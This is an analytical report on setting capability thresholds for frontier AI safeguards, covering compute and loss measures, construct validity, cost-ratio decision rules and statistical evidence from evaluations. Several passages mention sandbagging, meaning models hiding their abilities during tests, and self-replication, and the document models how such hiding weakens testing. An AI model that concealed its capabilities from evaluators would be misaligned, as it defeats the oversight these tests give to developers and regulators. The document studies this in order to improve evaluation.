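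Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws with compute thresholds mostly assume that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models weaken that assumption because they gain ability by using more computing power on each answer. More efficient training weakens it further. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

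This matters less if the threshold only selects which developers must look for danger. Under the European law, crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation that informs the choice of safeguards. This spares small companies training small models the paperwork and prevents large ones from avoiding testing by claiming that their models are probably harmless. But training compute is a poor basis for choosing a particular model's safeguards, because two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses or software flaws.

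### Composite indices and direct estimates of risk

A composite index includes the effects of later training, which both loss and compute can miss. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind the Epoch index. It gives each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D, and each benchmark a slope α that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

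score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Because the method places easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, it can compare models that never took the same tests. The original study combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. In simulations, the method could detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months, which makes such an index useful for thresholds about automated research.

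The index is much less useful for measuring specific dangers. Ho and colleagues call the assumption of a single capability an oversimplification, and a sharp improvement in one dangerous skill would hardly change the average. Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks. Unlike compute, the index is available only after someone has tested the model.

At the other extreme, a policy could state directly how much risk is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave as one example a rule that a model must not increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered such rules more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only through the harm it makes likely. But they thought risk was much harder to estimate reliably.

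Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and a model doubles that chance. The model then adds 0.02 expected attacks a year. But if there might be 5 to 80 groups, and the model might multiply their chances by 1.3 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.0015 to 0.16. The highest value is about a hundred times the lowest, and a reasonable limit on added attacks could easily fall between them.

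Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company can then justify the capability threshold it chose without estimating the number of attackers again for every model. They argued that risk estimates should influence decisions more directly if the estimates become more reliable, and that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

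| Measure | Known before training? | Comparable across developers? | Tracks harm? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan | Yes, with common counting rules | Weakly, and less as methods improve | Fairly, if auditors see the records |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with shared test data and a correction for tokens | Weakly, since it omits later training | No, without technical audits |
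| Composite index | No | Yes, under the same test conditions | Partly, but can hide a single dangerous skill | Partly |
| Capability test | No | Yes, with the same tasks and equal elicitation | Well in parts of cyber security, less well in biology | Only if outsiders can try to raise the score |
| Direct risk estimate | Only as a forecast | Rarely, because assumptions differ | Yes, if the estimate is right | No, because small changes in assumptions matter |

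The measures a developer knows early are mostly those least closely related to harm. A law can combine different measures by using compute to decide who must test, loss to decide when they must test again, and capability tests to decide which safeguards they need. A faster fall in loss would be a good reason to run the next biology tests sooner, even if nobody can say what a loss of 0.7 implies about a model's ability in biology.

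### Construct validity

The column on harm concerns construct validity, or whether scores match the real ability. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They argued that one comparison can't validate a test of such a quality, and that researchers have to state how the quality should relate to things they can observe, then check whether the scores follow that pattern.

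A measure of a dangerous ability should agree with other good tests of that ability. Its scores should not rise merely because a model has improved at something irrelevant, such as a particular answer format. It should also predict what people can do with the model in realistic conditions. Multiple-choice biology questions covered the right subject but failed to predict how well novices would do in the lab.

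Pretraining loss is a valid measure of how well a model predicts text, because that is all it measures. The evidence that it tracks general ability is mixed. Among Ivanov's open models, loss and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in the index, but at OpenAI the loss and the index diverged for almost three years. Loss has hardly been validated as a measure of any particular danger. Pachocki's list of abilities and losses comes from one company, and he drew it up after the abilities had appeared.

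The validity of a measure can also change once decisions depend on it. OpenAI's published loss figures come from years when it had a strong incentive to make its models predict text as well as possible, so they can't show how closely loss would track ability if a company had to stop training at a loss of 0.7.

### Risks without a number

Measurement also affects which dangers a policy covers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds only for areas that meet five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and substantially new, and the harm must be too sudden or too hard to reverse for a later response to be enough. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, so the tests must have construct validity.

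This criterion is reasonable, because when nobody can measure a threshold, the company has to decide by opinion whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic found with automated research. But the criterion also leaves some possible dangers without a trigger for safeguards. The framework puts several of these in a research category, including sandbagging (a model hiding its abilities) and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI promises to study them but sets no High or Critical level for them. Sandbagging has no threshold partly because it is so hard to test.

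The criterion depends on more than whether a test exists, as persuasion shows. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber security, weapons and autonomy, and the company rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in the 2025 version and now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

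Yet persuasion is easier to test than many biological abilities. Researchers can show messages to randomly chosen volunteers and measure how much their opinions change, as Karnofsky suggested for his persuasion threshold in 2024. It is harder to link changed opinions to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, such as thousands of deaths. A manipulated election could contribute to harm on that scale, but the harm would depend on so many other decisions that the results of an experiment on volunteers would not track it closely. Persuasion may also fail the criterion that harm be sudden or irreversible, so difficulty of measurement may not be the only reason OpenAI removed it.

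A company can still limit such a danger without measuring the ability. OpenAI's rule against using its models for political campaigning applies no matter how persuasive a model is. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access a system has to sensitive assets, which the company can look up. Such rules don't automatically become stricter as models improve, but a company can apply them without waiting for a test result.

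## Setting a trigger when the two errors cost different amounts

A capability test usually leaves some doubt about whether a model is above the threshold for safeguards, so the developer has to decide how likely that must be before acting. Doctors have the same problem when a patient may have a disease, the test is sometimes wrong, and the treatment has side effects. Their solution also works for AI models, but the numbers it needs are much harder to find.

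### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the threshold. *F* is the loss from a false alarm, including delays and lost work for legitimate users. *M* is the loss from a missed detection, which is the average harm the safeguards would have prevented minus the losses they would have caused.

Leaving the safeguards off has an expected cost of p × M. Applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Applying them is therefore the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

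p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off for triggering safeguards is a 50 percent probability that the model has the dangerous capability. If a missed detection is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent. At 100 times, it is about 1 percent. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not give a number for how far below a threshold a model had to be to avoid the stronger safeguards, and this rule would provide one.

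### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that before any testing, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is above the threshold. Its test gives a positive result for 70 percent of dangerous models and a negative result for 90 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would be negative for 60 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones, so 60 of the 780 models with a negative result would be dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

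P(dangerous, given a negative result) = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.077

After a negative result, the probability is still 7.7 percent, which is above the 4.8 percent cut-off, so the safeguards go on. They would also go on after a positive result, which would raise the probability to 64 percent. The developer could have skipped the test, because neither result changes the decision. A negative result would justify leaving the safeguards off only if the test detected more than 82 percent of dangerous models.

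Kaur (2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab. If O is the odds of danger before the test and L is M ÷ F, a negative result must multiply the odds by no more than 1 ÷ (L × O). Here that is 1 ÷ (20 × 0.25), or one fifth. The test in the example falls short because a negative result only cuts the odds to a third of their earlier value.

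The share of dangerous models a test must catch depends heavily on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing, and on how bad missing a dangerous model is compared with flagging a safe one. The figures in the table are for a test that clears 90 percent of safe models, whatever share of dangerous models it catches.

| Probability before the test | After a negative result (70% detection) | Detection needed if a miss costs 5 times as much | 20 times | 100 times |
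|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | No test needed | 15% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.6% | No test needed | 60% | 92% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 28% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 25% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

"No test needed" means the probability is already below the cut-off. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a medical test is worth doing. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below one threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a second, higher threshold. For the AI test in the example, at a cost ratio of 20 and ignoring the cost of testing, the two thresholds are about 0.7 percent and 13 percent. A developer should base its decision on this test only if its starting probability is between them.

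These calculations treat the test's error rates as known, which they rarely are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods do not reliably assess what models can do. If the detection rate in the example could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, the probability after a negative result would range from 12 to 2.7 percent, which includes values above and below the cut-off.

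Kaur proposes that evaluators use a positive control, a model known to have the ability, to measure how often their procedure detects that ability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Password-locked models could serve this purpose for coding or mathematics. In biology, no model is known to be above the threshold, so any detection rate is partly a guess.

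### What no successes in ten attempts proves

Evaluators often report that a model never succeeded. If its true success rate is π, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 26 percent. A two-sided interval extends to 31 percent because it leaves only 2.5 percent for error on each side. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time, yet an attacker who could try 20 times would probably succeed at least once.

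Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommended this formula for small drug trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small group was harmed. By the same formula, it takes 59 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent.

The attempts must be independent, and developers' reports often make this hard to judge. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several developers reported results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts allowed at each, and Google counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts at each. If a model fails ten challenges 30 times each, the evaluators have 300 failures but only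 ten different challenges. A report of "0%" without the number of attempts is even weaker evidence, because the figure may be rounded.

A clean result can still be good evidence when a dangerous model would fail the test often. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to a certain share of prompts with one that does so half as often. If a missed detection is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the two possibilities start out equally likely, 915 clean answers are enough to justify treating the model as the one with the lower rate when the higher rate is 1 percent. When the higher rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000. These counts apply only to prompts like those in the test, so even a long clean record doesn't rule out harm from other kinds of requests.

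### Several tests

Developers run many tests, and a cautious policy might apply safeguards if any of them is positive. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm on a safe model. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. But if each test detects 70 percent of dangerous models, all five will miss a dangerous model only 0.2 percent of the time.

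The table compares this policy with others, using the same 20 percent starting probability and treating a missed detection as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Safe models given safeguards | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never apply safeguards | 100% | 0% | 4.00 F |
| Follow a single test | 30% | 10% | 1.28 F |
| Always apply safeguards | 0% | 100% | 0.80 F |
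| Apply them if any of five tests is positive | 0.2% | 41% | 0.34 F |
| Apply them if at least two of five are positive | 3% | 8% | 0.19 F |

Following a single mediocre test costs more than always applying the safeguards. At this cost ratio, a false alarm rate of 41 percent is reasonable if it means almost never missing a dangerous model. Requiring two positive results is better still if all five tests measure the same ability. But if they cover different routes to a weapon, a dangerous model might test positive on only one of them, and the safeguards wouldn't be triggered.

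Real tests also tend to fail together. If one dangerous model in ten hides its ability on every test, the expected cost of the "any of five" policy rises from 0.34 F to 0.74 F, barely better than permanent safeguards. A test that works differently, such as training the model on a demonstration to bring out what it is hiding, would help where more tests of the same kind would not.

### A formal model of late detection

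The calculations so far concern one model at one time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled what happens as AI systems keep improving. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test has detected as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level, the chance of having missed a crossing is

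e^(−k(y − y*))

Here y* is the threshold and y is the system's true level. The chance of a miss is 100 percent when the system reaches the threshold and falls as the system moves further past it. With k at 0.5, the chance is still 61 percent when the system is one level above the threshold.

In one of Bova and colleagues' illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With fairly weak tests at every level, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10 percent. If testing becomes much thinner above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators ran out of money, the chance rises to 40 percent. If the threshold itself is in the thinly tested range, the chance exceeds 80 percent, even with strong tests at the lower levels. These numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues say the detection rates of real tests are hard to work out.

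They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and harder tests for what comes next. Developers that test only near the frontier fall further behind, and those that test only at the threshold can't see an AI model approaching it. A low threshold also does better in their model because it gives evaluators more chances to notice a crossing. But their model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it doesn't count the false alarms a low threshold could cause. A developer could use it to estimate how likely a miss is, but would still need the cost-ratio rule to decide how many false alarms to accept.

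### Whose costs count

F and M have no agreed values. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers one way to estimate M for biology, using historical cases, expert opinion and forecasts based on similar events to turn test results into an estimate of added risk. Estimates can vary widely even where data are plentiful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If M is uncertain by a factor of ten, the cut-off is uncertain by almost as much, falling from 4.8 percent when M is 20 times F to 0.5 percent when M is 200 times F.

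M also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the expected harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for access limited to trusted customers, and possibly higher when anyone can download the weights. The same test result could therefore justify a limited release and rule out an open one.

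The developer and the public also bear different shares of the harm from each error. Suppose a missed detection does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so its cut-off is 33 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for society. At the 7.7 percent from the earlier example, the developer would leave the safeguards off even if it judged the evidence correctly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a similar disagreement over who should face audits, since some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits and others would rather let a dangerous company escape scrutiny.

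The formula also assumes that the developer must decide now, but waiting may bring better evidence. In the example, permanent safeguards cost 0.80 F, while following a test with 90 percent detection would cost 0.48 F. Waiting for that test is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the difference, 0.32 F. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology and seeing what happens. Learning by doing is dangerous when the expansion can't be reversed, so waiting is more valuable before a company publishes a model's weights than before a release it can still restrict.

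### When precaution becomes permanent

A developer that applies safeguards at a 5 percent chance of danger will apply them very often, and may never remove them, because ruling danger out gets harder as models improve. Critics can fairly object that the condition in "if a model can do X, apply Y" is then empty, since Y applies whatever the tests show.

The record gives this objection some support, since neither Anthropic's precaution over Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's in biology has ended in a published finding. The arithmetic also supports it, because at a starting probability of 20 percent, the example test could not change the decision. If a missed detection were 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a negative result would rule out the danger only if the test detected more than 99.6 percent of dangerous models. No biology test comes close, so anyone who thinks the harm is that large has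 in effect decided on permanent safeguards before running a test.

Permanent safeguards are reasonable if their burden is small compared with the harm. Many industries apply precautions to every product without testing whether each one needs them. The condition also separates a developer's strongest models from its weakest, whose starting probability is well below the cut-off. The objection is much more serious when the safeguard is burdensome. Permanently pausing training over a 5 percent probability of a dangerous capability would amount to a ban, and a developer that expects a ban has a strong reason to report lower probabilities.

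A precaution does not become less justified just because time passes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish a system's weights, compares the losses from each year of delay with the harm that would build up without it. If both grow at a steady rate, their ratio is the same after five years as after one. Only new evidence about the model, or a change in those losses or harms, can justify removing safeguards. For example, equally capable models might become freely available, so that filters on one company's product no longer prevented much harm.

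### Keeping the condition meaningful

One remedy is an expiry date, which would force the developer to reconsider. If the safeguards lapsed after a year, however, a developer could get rid of them by running no tests, so it would be safer for the date to trigger a review while the safeguards stay in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo provide some theoretical support for limits that change over time. In their model, a regulator caps how fast a company may expand a technology and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Such a cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

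A review is useful only if someone has gathered new evidence, so activating safeguards as a precaution should come with a duty to keep testing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that crossing a risk threshold could require further in-depth evaluations, some of them by outsiders. Under the cost-ratio rule, a perfect test in the example would save the whole 0.80 F that permanent safeguards cost on average, or up to $80 million if F were $100 million. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, though its statistical power was too low to give a clear answer. Testing has to be a duty because a company that has already built its safeguards and expects to need them for the next model has a much smaller F, and so has little reason of its own to pay for an answer.

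Safeguards also vary in strictness, and each can have its own cut-off. Suppose filters cost 1 unit and prevent a net harm of 20, while delaying release costs 10 units and prevents a further 30. The developer should turn on the filters when the chance that the model is dangerous reaches 4.8 percent, and delay release when it reaches 25 percent. A model with a 7.7 percent chance of being dangerous would get the filters and be released without delay. OpenAI responded to its doubt about GPT-6 Astra in a similarly graded way, pausing only the work that did not meet its new security requirements.

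Other industries use similar steps. Koessler and her co-authors describe British nuclear regulation, which treats a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle treats a missed danger as worse than an unnecessary expense, though critics call it vague.

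Developers can also fix in advance which scores will rule a dangerous capability in and which will rule it out. Kaur wants them to register their decision criteria before testing, and Bova and colleagues suggest also recording what results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger were wrong. Anthropic did not treat Opus 4's rule-in score on a virology task as decisive. Registered criteria would prevent this only if they were binding, or at least required the developer to explain any departure in writing.

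*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), a statistics paper that is not about AI safety, studies the gap between two such levels. A method can keep both kinds of error low among the cases it decides if it may leave others undecided. The paper also warns against judging a method by its overall error rate. If one model in 20 is dangerous, a test that clears every model is wrong only 5 percent of the time but misses every dangerous one. Whoever sets a capability trigger also has to decide in advance what happens to undecided models. Under the cost-ratio rule, they would usually get the safeguards, and the share of models left undecided would be a useful measure of whether the tests are improving.

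The developer still has an interest in a low estimate. Kaur argues that changing the methods cannot resolve that conflict, and that evaluation needs to be independent. Koessler and her co-authors propose notifying the board or a regulator when a risk threshold is crossed, and possibly letting them veto a release. They would also have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person could easily bias the total. An outside body could also set the cost ratio, because doing so means judging how much risk the public should bear and takes no special knowledge of the model. The developer could then dispute the evidence, but it could not raise the cut-off from 4.8 to 33 percent by counting only its own losses.
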